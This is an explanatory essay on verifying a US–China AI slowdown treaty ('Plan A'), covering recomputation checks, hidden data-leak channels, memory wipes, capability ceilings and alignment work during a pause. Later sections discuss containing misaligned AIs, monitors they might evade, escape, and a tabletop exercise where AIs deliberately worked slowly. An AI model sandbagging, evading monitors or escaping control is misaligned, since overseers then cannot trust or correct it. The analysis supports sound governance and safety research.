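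Some mismatches are more incriminating than others. If the operator can't produce the data behind a hash, it has failed the check outright. If the recomputed output is different, the operator may have lied, or a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in memory. If the three sets of computers disagree with each other, at least one of them is faulty or compromised. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system in advance for typical false alarms, and to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly detailed disclosures that ends in an explanation. The governments would still have to decide whether an unexplained mismatch was a violation.

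The parties also need to limit the number of faults, because the inspectors' equipment can leak one bit of secret information each time it deliberately causes a fault.

### Why inference is easier to certify than training

Inference divides easily into small, separate jobs. A few hundred chips can hold a complete model and answer questions without exchanging much data with the rest of the site. The traffic inspectors need to examine is mainly text, which takes up little space. Each answer depends on the model, the question and some settings, so inspectors can recompute one answer without repeating the site's other work. The model's weights also stay the same, so inspectors can compare them with a list of approved models.

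In training, thousands of chips constantly exchange large sets of numbers, so inspectors would have to treat the whole cluster as one unit or tap its internal links, which carry far more data than its external ones. Each step also starts from the weights the previous step produced, so to recompute step 50,000, inspectors would need the complete state of the run after step 49,999. For a large model, that could be many terabytes.

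*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes checking training by recomputing only part of it. Its system, AFTUNE, splits a model into blocks of layers and records hashes of the numbers that pass between them. A customer can choose one block and a few training steps for an enclave to recompute. AFTUNE is meant for customers who pay a company to adapt a model, and they have to trust the enclave. The same idea might work if the enclave were replaced by three sets of computers, controlled by parties that distrust one another, though operators would have to store a lot of data.

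The difference in data volume also makes it possible to obstruct training physically. Plan A would remove the fast network between racks at inference sites and limit the slower one. Suppose the limit is 10 megabytes a second for each rack, which should be enough for text. A rack would then take about 28 hours to send a full set of updates for a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, whereas ordinary training exchanges updates every few seconds. Some training methods exchange compressed updates much less often, however, and nobody knows how well they would work across thousands of racks. The limit would certainly slow training, but it is hard to say by how much.

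Even a reliable inference-only certificate would leave a large gap, because an approved model can do forbidden work, such as AI research outside the research data centres or writing training data for a more capable successor. Cankaya considers the use of approved models for banned purposes the hardest violation to detect. Recomputation shows only that the model produced the output, so a reviewer, probably another AI system in the isolated group, has to judge what the output was for. These judgements will sometimes be wrong, but inspectors can recheck old records with better software, so a cheating operator could still be caught later.

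A sensible agreement would probably certify most sites for inference only and allow training at as few sites as possible. Inspectors could then be at the training sites all the time, which would partly make up for the weaker technical checks.

### How many jobs inspectors need to check

Inspectors need to recompute only a small sample of the recorded jobs. Suppose 0.1% of the recorded jobs are illicit and inspectors recompute 5,000 chosen at random. The chance that all 5,000 are legitimate is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so inspectors have about a 99.3% chance of catching at least one illicit job.

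| Share of recorded jobs that are illicit | Chance that 5,000 checks catch at least one | Checks needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Almost 100% | About 460 |
| 0.1% | 99.3% | About 4,600 |
| 0.01% | 39% | About 46,000 |
| 0.001% | 5% | About 460,000 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on how many jobs a site handles. A billion jobs need about as many checks as ten million. If China used 3% of its declared jobs for a secret project, around 150 checks would give a 99% chance of finding at least one of those jobs.

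Repeated checks also make cheating easier to catch. If 0.01% of jobs are illicit and inspectors make 5,000 checks a month, they have a 39% chance of finding an illicit job in the first month and a 99.8% chance over a year. Cankaya points out that an ordinary hacker can fail many times and try again, but a single failure would expose a government that wants to keep its cheating secret. A year may be too long to wait, though, if AI research is moving quickly.

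All of this assumes that the taps record everything. If 90% of the illicit jobs in the first example bypass them, only about 0.01% of the recorded jobs are illicit, and the chance of detection falls from 99.3% to 39%. If all of them bypass the taps, the chance is zero, however many jobs the inspectors check.

The calculation assumes that the operator cannot predict which jobs inspectors will choose, that inspectors can recognise an illicit job by recomputing it, and that jobs are of similar size. If sizes vary widely, one illicit job might use as much compute as a million ordinary ones and would be very unlikely to appear in the sample. The agreement could deal with this by limiting the compute that a single job may use, or by making larger jobs more likely to be chosen.

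False alarms would be a problem at the scale Cankaya has in mind, which is millions of checks a day. If honest jobs failed once in a million checks, five million checks a day would still produce about five false alarms. Investigators could probably handle that, but with a failure rate of one in a thousand there would be 5,000 a day, and investigators could easily miss a real violation among them.

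### Work that leaves no record

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues designed a gateway that sits between a data centre and the outside world. It computes hashes of all the traffic, overwrites parts of each message that could carry hidden information, and sends messages on a fixed schedule. Some of the overwriting requires random numbers, which the two sides generate jointly so that neither can choose them.

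The largest remaining leak is through the model's answers, where an operator can hide information if inspectors tolerate small rounding differences. For a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the leak could reach about 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case in which the operator controls every answer. Exactly reproducible inference could bring the leak close to zero. An operator could also disguise messages as hardware failures, but only at about a thousand bits a day.

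During a slowdown, though, even a thousand bits could be useful to a company hiding its research. A model's weights take up a lot of space, but the result of an experiment may not. A company that secretly compared two training methods would only need to learn which one worked. The Oxford paper describes the danger of hidden work with very small outputs and leaves it to other checks, such as measuring how much work the chips do. The gateway also doesn't limit hidden information coming into the data centre, and it doesn't help if information can leave by another route. Guards and sensors would have to rule out secret radio links, signals sent through the power supply, and similar channels.

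Power meters could provide another check. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results, which can give the site's power use a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) presents a detector that follows this rhythm even when its pace drifts, and estimates what it would cost an operator to hide it. Its power data come from a mathematical model of a data centre. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) checks whether the electric current measured on a real H200 chip fits the declared work. Real measurements are more convincing, but one chip's signal should be much clearer than the combined signal from a large site running many different jobs.

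### Erasing memory to remove hidden work

Inspectors could also require operators to erase their machines' memory regularly, so that a hidden training run would lose its progress. *Memory Wipes* describes early experiments by Amodo Design, a British engineering firm. The machine fills its memory with numbers calculated from a starting value that the inspector supplies. The inspector then asks for the numbers at randomly chosen locations. If the machine answers correctly and quickly enough, it must have stored the numbers, which leaves no room for anything else.

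A dishonest operator might keep hidden data on a machine and have it recalculate the missing numbers when asked. To prevent this, Amodo makes each number depend on a long series of earlier ones. Its test processor can perform about 40,900 of the necessary calculations in a millisecond, the assumed time limit for an answer, so Amodo uses only numbers that would take at least 65,536 calculations to reproduce.

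These numbers are slow to produce. In one example, the machine must calculate more than 2,000 numbers for each one it keeps, and filling 130 gibibytes of memory would take about 61 hours. Dividing the memory into smaller sections made the process much faster. Amodo estimates from its tests that a tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips would take 43 minutes, not counting disks.

Disks are the main difficulty. Amodo's one-terabyte test disk took about 95 minutes to fill, because it slowed to a small fraction of its advertised speed. A GB200 system has about 15 terabytes of disk space, which would take roughly 24 hours to fill at that rate. The often-repeated figure of 24 hours is therefore an extrapolation from one slow disk, not the measured time for a whole rack. Writing to several disks in parallel could shorten it considerably. According to some reports, the wipe would also leave more than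 100 terabytes of a rack untouched. This is hard to reconcile with Amodo's expectation of less than one gibibyte, unless the larger figure includes disks that the 43-minute version skips.

A 43-minute wipe every day would take up about 3% of the chips' working time, while a 24-hour wipe every week would take up 14%. Operators might accept the daily wipe but would surely resist the weekly one. Moving the disks out of the racks that run models would probably be better, and Amodo plans to study this option. Inspectors would still have to wipe all the connected machines at the same time, since an operator could otherwise move hidden data from one to another. Network switches have memory too, and Amodo hasn't yet worked out how to wipe it.

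### What engineers have built so far

Amodo is also building a pilot of the main method, with network taps and recomputation on a rack of H200 chips. The pilot concentrates on inference. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives examples of claims that operators might eventually prove: that a site does only inference, that its model has passed certain safety tests, or that a training run follows agreed code and data.

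Lucid Computing, a startup that works on the same problem, is preparing a more adversarial test that will take 18 months. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes two servers with eight H100 chips each, inside a government-funded research institute that runs its own work on them. Lucid wants to verify where the chips are, what they are doing and which model they have loaded. The institute chooses the attacks without showing Lucid its plan, and the parties have agreed to publish the results even if the system fails. This is a much better test than letting a company attack its own product.

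One of Lucid's targets is to estimate computing work from power use with an error of no more than 10%. That would help to spot large discrepancies, but it would be far too imprecise to verify a treaty by itself. If China had 18 million H100-equivalents, 10% would be 1.8 million, more than three times the size of the scenario's hidden project. Errors at different sites might partly cancel out, but an operator that wanted to cheat would make sure they didn't.

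Lucid Computing also summarises Amodo's review of progress across the field. The algorithms for recomputation have advanced a good deal, while most of what would turn them into a working system has not. The review rates four areas as not on track:

- the security of the recomputation servers
- reporting
- proof that the taps are installed correctly
- physical security and audits

Nobody has seriously tried to attack recomputation systems yet. The remaining work mostly looks like engineering rather than basic research, so more money might help fairly quickly. But the sampling calculation depends on this work, because its 99.3% chance of detection means very little unless someone can show that the taps cover every cable.

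Very few people are working on any of this. The head of Amodo, writing as tomsmilton in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, estimates that about 15 engineers worldwide work on it full-time and that total spending on the technical work so far is less than £15 million. Amodo would benefit from more funding, so it has a reason to emphasise the shortage, but workshop attendance also suggests that the field is small. About 40 people attended a workshop that Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, calls the first of its kind.

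### Cost and time

There is no good estimate yet of what a complete system would cost. Cankaya thinks operators and politicians would accept equipment that costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. These percentages are targets. At the scenario's price of roughly $10,000 each, 200 million H100-equivalents would be worth $2 trillion. Monitoring all of them would cost $20 billion at 1%, or $200 billion at 10%. The price of computing power will probably fall by 2029, which would reduce both figures.

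Even $20 billion would be small compared with the cost of the data centres, though it is more than a thousand times what anyone has spent on research so far. The research itself should be cheap. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version of their gateway in a few months, with parts that cost less than the team's time. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, around 2,500 times as much. This gap looks manageable, because other researchers have built hardware that does some of the same work at full speed.

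*Introducing Plan A* estimates one to two years, which seems optimistic for a system that could withstand a hostile government. Lucid expects to spend 18 months on 16 chips and says that scaling to 100,000 is an unsolved problem. If engineers put a separate boundary around every 250 chips, a 100,000-chip site would have 400 boundaries. They would have to install taps at each one, and both governments would have to be satisfied that no cable bypassed the taps. The estimate is more believable for a basic inference check at the largest sites, particularly if governments start funding it now.

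*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that early research would reduce both the cost of verification and the security worries about it. Most of this work doesn't require a treaty, or even friendly relations with China. If governments wait for an agreement before funding it, they will probably have to rely on inspectors and spies for the agreement's first year or two.

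### What to require before relying on the system

Designers of an agreement should first decide how much undetected cheating it can survive. Plan A already accepts the risk of a hidden project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. Cheating at declared sites would add to this, so it seems reasonable to limit it to perhaps a tenth of that, or 50,000. For China, that would be about 0.3% of its declared computing power. The technical checks should be able to detect misuse on that scale within weeks. Power meters, memory wipes or another method should confirm that the taps aren't missing a similar amount.

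The system should then run for several months at a working data centre with thousands of chips. One team, with help from a national intelligence agency, should try to hide training and forbidden inference. Another should try to steal weights and customer data through the monitoring equipment. The testers should also plant a known share of illicit jobs, say 0.1% of the total. If 5,000 checks repeatedly fail to find any of them, the equipment is failing to detect something that the calculations treat as detectable.

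The same trial would show how often honest sites fail a check and how long it takes to find out why. Both governments should practise a full investigation before they need a real one. They also need a rule for broken equipment, because an operator could otherwise do forbidden work whenever a tap failed. For example, the rule could require the operator to stop the affected chips until the tap is working again, and to wipe their memory before restarting them.

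Baker and colleagues warn that verification can also concentrate information and power. The monitoring equipment shouldn't let one government read the other's data or switch off its chips. If an agreement includes a way to disable chips remotely, several parties should have to approve its use.

Training sites should face a higher standard than inference sites because the technical checks on them are less developed. Lifland and colleagues' proposal to start with weaker verification can still work if the first rules are simple enough for people to check. A data centre that hasn't passed the tests could run an approved model while resident inspectors watch, or stay switched off, but it shouldn't be allowed to train a new model.

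## Permitted uses of AI during the slowdown

Most of what people do with AI today would stay legal under Plan A. In the first and strictest period, which starts in 2029, governments stop all new training for about six months. Companies keep serving customers with existing models while engineers fit monitoring equipment in the data centres. Training then resumes at new, more secure sites. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander expects existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, to train the new models and sell access to them. Customers anywhere in the world could use models up to the current capability ceiling.

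### Free, monitored and forbidden uses

The rules depend more on where the work happens than on its purpose.

| Use | Status | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial use | Mostly free | Approved models, running in declared data centres |
| AI work on safety research | Monitored | Training and experiments only in research data centres, with published methods |
| AI work on more capable AI | Monitored up to the ceiling, forbidden above it | The same, and governments can ban a method |
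| Military use | Partly monitored | No secret training; other limits unclear |
| AI-run industry and robotics | Monitored | Permits for compute and robots; fast growth only in zones open to inspectors |
| Releasing the weights of a new model | Forbidden from about 2030 | None |

Safety research gets no exemption because inspectors may not be able to tell it apart from capability research. Kokotajlo warned in the 80,000 Hours interview that a company could disguise the training of a superintelligent AI as harmless alignment work and government auditors might not notice.

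Military use is the hardest to classify. According to Hamamoto, a footnote in the scenario concedes that armed forces would prepare offensive options under any of the plans, including Plan A. An army could presumably use approved models like any other customer, but it couldn't secretly train its own, and an AI-run arms industry would have to grow in view of the rival's inspectors. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Chinese leaders might fully understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI of their own to a consortium that constrains military development. This is a serious objection, and American generals might well have the same preference.

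Kokotajlo would leave some other bans for later negotiation. For example, the two countries could agree to have AI refuse to help with political advertisements, or not to train it to be extremely persuasive. He opposes a ban on AI lie detectors, however, because a government that built one in secret could use it on everyone else while its own leaders avoided it. A secret persuasion system would be dangerous for the same reason, but giving everyone a very persuasive AI would not protect anybody, whereas voters could use public lie detectors to check on politicians.

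### Customers' privacy

Conversations with a chatbot would be at least as private as they are now. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A calls for "zero data retention" in consumer AI, so companies wouldn't store what customers write. Current practice is less strict. After a mass shooter killed eight people in Canada in February, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the attacker's account months earlier. About a dozen employees had reportedly debated whether to alert the authorities.

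Zero retention is hard to reconcile with the rest of the plan. Companies have to log risky uses, and under Cankaya's verification design, operators keep a copy of all traffic so that inspectors can recompute a sample. As a compromise, operators could store encrypted records for a few weeks, then delete everything once inspectors have checked the sample. But inspectors then couldn't recheck old records with better software.

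Kokotajlo hopes that AI auditors will eventually ease this problem. An auditor would examine records where they are stored, answer one narrow question (such as whether anyone had broken a particular rule), and then delete itself. The technology doesn't really exist yet. His interviewer worried that a would-be dictator could still access the underlying data. Kokotajlo replied that governments already collect a great deal of data, and that he wants to limit what they do with it.

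### Keeping the weights inside the building

Companies may sell a model's answers, but the weights have to stay in the data centre. RAND, an American research organisation, warned in 2024 that stolen weights would give an attacker an almost unrestrained ability to abuse a model. The thief could, for instance, remove its training to refuse dangerous requests. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on input from 21 security experts, notes that weights are nonetheless easier to protect than most secrets because they take up terabytes, which nobody can memorise or pass on in conversation.

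In Plan A, guards search people for storage devices, and the bandwidth limit slows any theft over the network. Alexander writes that copying out the weights would take decades, but at the *Transparency Plan*'s limit of one megabyte a second, copying a ten-terabyte model would take less than four months.

Sites that serve customers are harder to secure because they need a fast connection. A site that sends text to a million customers at once, at 200 bytes a second each, sends 200 megabytes a second in total. A ten-terabyte model could be copied out over the same connection in about 14 hours. Limiting the connection's speed does little to protect the model, so security depends on checking that the outgoing data are the model's answers.

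Kokotajlo thinks a crash programme could build sites secure against foreign governments in six months to a year. RAND judged in 2024 that adequate security would need much more investment than was then planned. Even a year therefore seems optimistic, particularly because the builders would also be installing untested verification equipment.

### Special economic zones

A special economic zone is an area where business rules differ from those in the rest of the country. China has used such zones since 1980 to attract foreign investment. In Plan A, these zones are where AI and robots may expand industry very quickly, and all parties to the agreement can inspect them.

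The zones are partly meant to prevent an industrial arms race. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows by 150% a year and China's by 100%. If they start out equal, the American economy is about nine times as large as China's after ten years, and could support an overwhelming military. Inspectors would also look for dangerous products, since the technology that cures cancer might help someone make a biological weapon. The zones would also keep 200-storey factories away from people's homes.

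Inspection would let the Chinese government see that it was falling behind, but only the permits for compute and robots could equalise growth.

The boundary of a zone would also be hard to define. AI systems in a data centre can do office work for customers anywhere, so the zones can only confine physical industry. Even that is difficult. Kokotajlo imagines people living in new apartment blocks built by large numbers of robots, so either those people live in the zones or many robots work outside them. A workable rule might allow robots to build houses anywhere but keep factories that make robots, chips or weapons inside the zones, since those factories allow the robot workforce to multiply.

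### How fast the slowdown would feel

"We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. The figures of 85% growth and 8% employment in the July version of the scenario came from the team's own economic model, and the team has since revised them. Hamamoto gives different figures from the version online in October, and reports that the team is uncertain about the numbers but confident that AI will transform the economy.

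| | July | October |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | About 85% in 2032–33 | About 50% in 2032 |
| Americans in paid work | 8% in 2036–37 | 52% in 2033, 17% in 2038 |
| Yearly citizens' dividend per person | $25,000 in 2033, $1.6 million in 2035 | $45,000 in 2032, about $1 million by 2035 |

The employment figures are shares of the whole population, many of whom don't work now. If about 62% have or want jobs today, an employment figure of 8% would mean that roughly one in eight of them had work, and 17% would mean more than one in four. The difference between the two figures is a large revision for three months. The dividend's dollar amounts are adjusted for inflation, but land would become more expensive and manufactured goods very cheap, so a million dollars would buy less land and many more manufactured goods than it does today.

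The growth comes from treating AIs and robots as a second workforce. The human population grows slowly, but Kokotajlo expects the number of AIs and robots to double once or twice a year, as fast as factories can make chips and machines. At first this hardly affects economic growth, because the new workforce is small. Once it does most of the work, the economy grows nearly as fast as the new workforce.

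The October figures allow a rough check of Kokotajlo's assumption. AIs and robots do about 20% of all work by value in 2032 and about 85% in 2035. For every 100 units of human work, that is 25 units in 2032 and 567 in 2035. If people keep working the same amount, total work rises from 125 to 667 units, or by about 75% a year. If human work falls by a third over those three years, total work grows by about 53% a year. In both cases the artificial workforce has to double about one and a half times a year or slightly less, which fits the assumption.

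So the result depends heavily on how fast factories can make robots. Suppose half of all work is physical, robots remain poor at it, and the economy needs office and physical work in fixed proportions. AI could then do all the office work for free, and all office workers could move to physical jobs. Output would double and then stop rising. If the doubling took five years, growth would average about 15% a year. The scenario also needs enough electricity, minerals and building sites for all those factories, and governments willing to issue the permits.

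Most economists expect far less growth. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which robots can do every task in an autonomous factory. Their median forecast for that scenario was 3.5% growth a year. The working paper of the same name puts growth in that scenario at around 4%, with 55% of people still in the labour force in 2050. Even in the extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is only 32% higher by 2030, less than one year's growth in *AI 2040*.

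The economists were assuming very capable AI and robots, so different views of the technology can't explain all of this gap. No large economy has ever grown by 50% in a year, which supports the economists, but no economy has had workers that a factory could produce. The best early evidence would be how long a robot factory takes to make enough robots to build and staff another factory. If that takes several years, the scenario's growth figures are much too high.

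### A company that improves its product with its own AI

Plan A would let software companies keep using AI to improve their products. A company could have an approved model repair its billing system or redesign its app. But having the model write training data for its successor would be AI research, which would have to happen in a research data centre.

Small errors in separating research from other uses would matter. Suppose a company has a million H100-equivalents and uses 20% of them for research. If it passes off research as customer service on 5% of the other 800,000, its research compute grows by 40,000 H100-equivalents, or a fifth.

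A harder case is a product that learns from its work. If it learns by changing its weights, the new weights won't match the approved ones, and inspectors should notice. If it only keeps written notes about past jobs and reads them before the next one, it may become much more capable without any change to its weights.

Kokotajlo illustrates how a dispute might go with a similar case, in which a Chinese company develops a way for AIs to learn on the job. This makes them much more capable but also defeats many alignment techniques. Because research is public, outsiders notice. If the Chinese regulator considers the method safe and the American government doesn't, the Americans can threaten tariffs or other diplomatic penalties. They would destroy compute only if they were terrified. This may be realistic, but companies would have little idea in advance of what is legal. A better rule would require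 a new safety test whenever a product keeps what it learns from one customer's job and uses it for others, whether or not its weights change.

Companies could also keep their best models for themselves. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, which is otherwise critical, praises the scenario's proposal to limit the gap between companies' internal and released models. Such a limit would also help with self-improving products, since outsiders could test models close to those the company was using.

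### More compute and better tools

A customer can get more out of a finished model by using more inference compute, running many copies, or connecting it to better software. Kokotajlo guesses that even if AI progress stopped today, over the next 20 years people would find enough new uses for existing models to transform society about as much as the internet did.

This makes a capability ceiling difficult to enforce. A regulator might test one copy of a model for an hour and find that it is no better than a good engineer. A customer could then run a thousand copies for a month, which together can do things that no single engineer can. The regulator therefore has to test models with plenty of compute and the best tools available, and repeat the tests as tools improve. It should also set the ceiling somewhat below the level it considers dangerous, because customers will invent tools it did not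 anticipate.

Limiting the compute that one customer can use for a single task would also help. The limit should be high enough not to affect ordinary businesses, and large projects such as drug discovery could get special permission to exceed it. Customers could try to split a task among several accounts, so companies would have to look for accounts working together, which would reduce privacy somewhat.

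### Open models already in circulation

Plan A would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030 but leave existing ones alone, according to Astral Codex Ten. Nobody would search people's computers. Owners of phones and laptops would not need a licence, because training one frontier model would take an estimated 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, linked together.

The agreement could treat adapting an existing open model as training when it happens in a declared data centre, but it couldn't stop people from adapting models on their own machines. Inspectors could stop large-scale use of a dangerous open model by taking it off the approved list, because nearly all powerful chips would be in declared sites, but a criminal with a few computers could still run it.

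The date of the ban therefore matters more than anything governments do afterwards. In July, Alexander expected open models to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos within 6 to 12 months. The US government had briefly banned Fable over fears of hacking and terrorism. If companies keep releasing better models until 2030, some very dangerous ones will already be public when the ban starts. It would make more sense to start forbidding releases above a certain capability level well before then.

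Plan A bans open weights and requires companies to publish their methods instead. The AI Futures Project hopes that dozens of companies will catch up with the frontier. Astral Codex Ten quotes its prediction that in 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, will have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, is less confident that this would protect users from censorship. A government could adopt the ban on open weights and ignore the duty to publish methods, or order foreign companies to block its citizens.

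### Whether people would stay in control

One reader in the forum discussion could not take seriously the idea that, after ten years with millions of human-level AIs and public algorithms, people would still get to decide whether to hand over power. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect trouble even sooner. According to Kokotajlo, they think officials would approve AIs that only seemed aligned.

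Kokotajlo replies that AIs no better than top experts are still controllable. Several AIs from other companies would watch each one, and testers would constantly try to get around the monitoring. Human experts could still judge whether the AIs' work was right, which they couldn't do with a superintelligence. Alexander adds that the AIs would be confined to guarded data centres. Both accept that these methods would fail against superintelligence, which is why the plan is to pause before reaching it.

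This reply is more convincing for AIs doing research inside a data centre than for AIs running much of the economy. An AI whose weights stay in one building can still control robots, write software and advise ministers elsewhere. The amount of monitoring needed would also be enormous. If a billion AIs each caused one false alarm a year, human reviewers would receive about 2.7 million a day, so other AIs would have to dismiss nearly all of them.

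People might also become too dependent on AI to switch it off. In the October version, AIs and robots do about 85% of all work by 2035, five years before the governments deliberately give up the ability to shut them down. Stopping them in 2035 would halt most of the economy and the payments that most families live on. Governments could test whether they can still manage without AI by regularly running hospitals, power stations and food supplies without it for a few days.

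## Raising the capability ceiling, pausing, and ending the pause

How quickly governments let AI improve partly determines how much people come to depend on it. Under Plan A, developers in all participating countries share one capability ceiling. The governments raise it in steps, hold it once AI reaches top-expert level, and remove it when they believe superintelligence would be safe.

| Time | What happens to the ceiling |
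|---|---|
| 2029 | Companies stop training new models for about six months |
| January 2030 | Training resumes at secure sites |
| Early 2030s | The United States and China raise the ceiling together |
| Mid-2030s | AI reaches top-expert level and the ceiling stops rising |
| About 2040 | The governments end the pause, and superintelligence follows |

The later dates are approximate. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours both that the long pause comes in the late 2030s and that AI stays at top-human level for most of the decade. Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* that the parties would spend about ten years using these systems to solve alignment, but a pause from the mid-2030s to 2040 would last only about five.

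### Raising the ceiling

Plan A has no global regulator. Each country regulates its own companies, watches what the others are doing, and complains when something frightens it. Kokotajlo expects a lot of yelling at first, and hopes that a more formal process run by technical experts will develop later. But since both countries are supposed to raise the ceiling at the same rate and at the same time, they need some common procedure from the beginning. It might work like this:

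1. A company that wants to train a more capable model applies to its own regulator. It describes the compute and methods it will use, predicts what the model will be able to do, and submits a safety case.
2. The regulator publishes the application. The other government, rival companies and outside researchers have 60 days to look for mistakes, and can run experiments on the company's existing models.
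3. If both governments are satisfied, they raise the ceiling for everyone on the same day.
4. The company pauses the training run at agreed points to test the model. If the model is clearly more capable than the company predicted, training stops.
5. The finished model works only inside a research data centre for several months. If nothing serious goes wrong, customers can use it, and companies can apply for the next rise.

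The prediction matters because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. In practice, the ceiling has to limit compute and methods before training, and measured ability afterwards. Predictions should be more reliable for larger versions of familiar systems than for new designs.

The evidence in the safety case should change as AI improves. For early increases in the capability ceiling, a company mainly has to show that it could contain the model even if the model were misaligned. Testers would play the part of a hostile AI and try to get past the monitoring, and the company would have to fix whatever they found. As the model gets closer to the level of top experts, the company should also have to show that the model is honest, because people will be relying on the model's research.

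Suppose the governments raise the ceiling ten times between 2030 and 2035, or once every six months. Kokotajlo thinks racing companies would make the same progress in about a year, so each step equals about five weeks of progress at racing speed. Six months seems a reasonable time to examine that much progress. Near the top, however, steps of this size are too large. In the scenario's forecast, racing companies get from top-expert level to superintelligence in two months, which is less than two steps. The last few steps should therefore be much smaller than the others, because a model more capable than predicted could end up well past the point where the parties meant to stop.

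A shared ceiling helps whoever is behind. If American companies reach it six months before Chinese ones, they have to wait while their competitors catch up using published methods. Plan A is designed to have this effect, but the leaders will usually argue for raising the ceiling and the followers for waiting.

Kokotajlo says governments can adjust the pace to keep legal developers ahead of a hidden project, but should not let them go too fast, because the hidden project would probably be stealing much of its progress from them. A government that wanted a higher ceiling could exploit this by claiming that a hidden project exists, which nobody could disprove. The parties should ask for evidence, such as a large number of missing chips, before they accept such a claim as a reason to speed up.

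### Stopping, and returning to an earlier model

Both governments should have to agree to a rise, but either one should be able to stop it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends something similar for a single large AI project. The project would define in advance the levels of risk at which development must halt, and both its technical staff and its leaders could call an emergency pause. In a treaty, the reasons for stopping might include:

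- a model that is much more capable than its developer predicted
- a model that evades its monitors during real work
- a weakness in containment that nobody can fix quickly
- stolen weights, or strong signs of a theft
- a government that blocks inspections

A country that is behind could misuse this power to keep the leaders from advancing. One remedy would be to let a single government stop the process for 90 days, but require published evidence for any extension. A false alarm would then cause a three-month delay, which is tolerable in a ten-year plan unless false alarms are constant.

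Going back to an earlier model is harder than stopping use of a new one. Inspectors can take the new model off the approved list, and companies can lock up its weights for investigation. But customers can return to the previous model only if companies have kept it available and other software still works with it. The parties could require companies to keep the last two approved models ready for use.

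The withdrawn model will also have left work behind, perhaps including security software, training data for its successor, and the code that monitors other AIs. If it was misaligned, it could have hidden flaws in any of these. Investigators might be able to check all of its work if it had run for only a few weeks inside one research data centre, but they would have almost no hope of doing so after two years of use across the economy. This is a strong reason for keeping new models in research data centres for several months, even though companies would lose revenue while they waited.

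### Why the pause comes at top-expert level

The pause is meant to come when AI can do large amounts of alignment research but is still weak enough that people can contain it and human experts can judge its work.

Alexander expects alignment to get gradually harder as AIs improve. They will act more independently, scheme more consistently, have options that never came up in training, and be clever enough to draw strange lessons from their training. Top-expert AIs will be harder to align than today's models but easier than later ones. The imperfect techniques that mostly work on today's models might mostly work on them too, but because those techniques could fail, the case for safety rests on containment.

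Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* similarly concludes that it is safest to hand the management of AI risk over to AIs when they are only a little above the minimum capability needed to automate safety research, safety measures and strategy, because containment becomes infeasible once AI is capable enough.

A later pause would provide more capable AIs to do the research. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a fallback plan for a world without a global pause, in which the leading companies wait until the last possible moment, when AIs are on the brink of superintelligence, and then use their lead to work on alignment. Alexander calls this plan dangerous, but if nobody can stop the race, he finds it hard to think of a better one. Governments that can stop the race have much less reason to let AI get so close to superintelligence before pausing.

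AI doesn't reach "top-expert level" in every field at once. By the time an AI matches the best alignment researchers, it may have been better than the best hackers for years, and hacking is one of the skills that matter most for containment. Alexander's partial answer is to create some misaligned AIs on purpose, under very tight control, and see what they can do. The data centres would then have to withstand the level of hacking and manipulation those AIs showed. Lower ceilings for a few dangerous skills would also make sense, although an excellent programmer would probably know something useful about breaking into computers.

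### The alignment work

During the slowdown, people would trust the AIs with more of the research as evidence about them improved.

| How far people trust the AIs | Main work | What has to be true before people rely on them more |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly at all | Research under constant monitoring | Testers can't defeat the monitoring |
| Somewhat | Finding and correcting dishonesty | The AIs do their best work and report it truthfully |
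| Enough to do most of the research | Methods that would hold for superintelligence | People can check that a method works |

At first, people would give untrusted AIs jobs whose results others can check, such as writing code or running an experiment that another team can repeat. Even an AI that can't escape might sabotage its research by working below its ability or leaving out a result that would expose it. The AI Futures Project runs tabletop exercises in which people play governments, companies and AIs. In one of them, the misaligned AIs deliberately worked slowly because they couldn't align the next generation even to themselves, while the humans kept telling them to hurry. A game is weak evidence about real AIs, but the motive is plausible.

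Alexander would also prepare to offer a trade to an AI that escaped or came close to escaping, instead of treating it as a complete enemy. This could give a misaligned AI a reason to settle for something modest, provided that it believed the offer.

Kokotajlo expects that once good monitoring is in place, developers will discover that their AIs are misaligned in fairly ordinary ways, such as sometimes being dishonest because of how they were trained. Researchers would change the training, study the effects, and look for better ways to read what the AIs were thinking. He imagines textbooks that explain when a model learns the concept of honesty and which part of the training makes it act on that concept. He thinks that with huge investment, a couple of years might be enough to produce AIs that are "non-robustly virtuous". They would be honest as far as anyone could tell, but nobody could guarantee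 that they would stay honest in a completely new situation, or that the AIs they built would be honest too.

A slowdown also lets developers choose safe but inefficient designs. Kokotajlo thinks that if AIs that reason in readable text needed ten times as much compute as the alternative, a world building data centres quickly could make up the difference in a year or two. In the scenario, compute grows about fivefold a year in the early 2030s, so this would take about 17 months. From 2034, compute at most doubles each year, so it would take at least three years and four months. Safety methods that need much more compute would therefore be easier to adopt before the long pause than during it.

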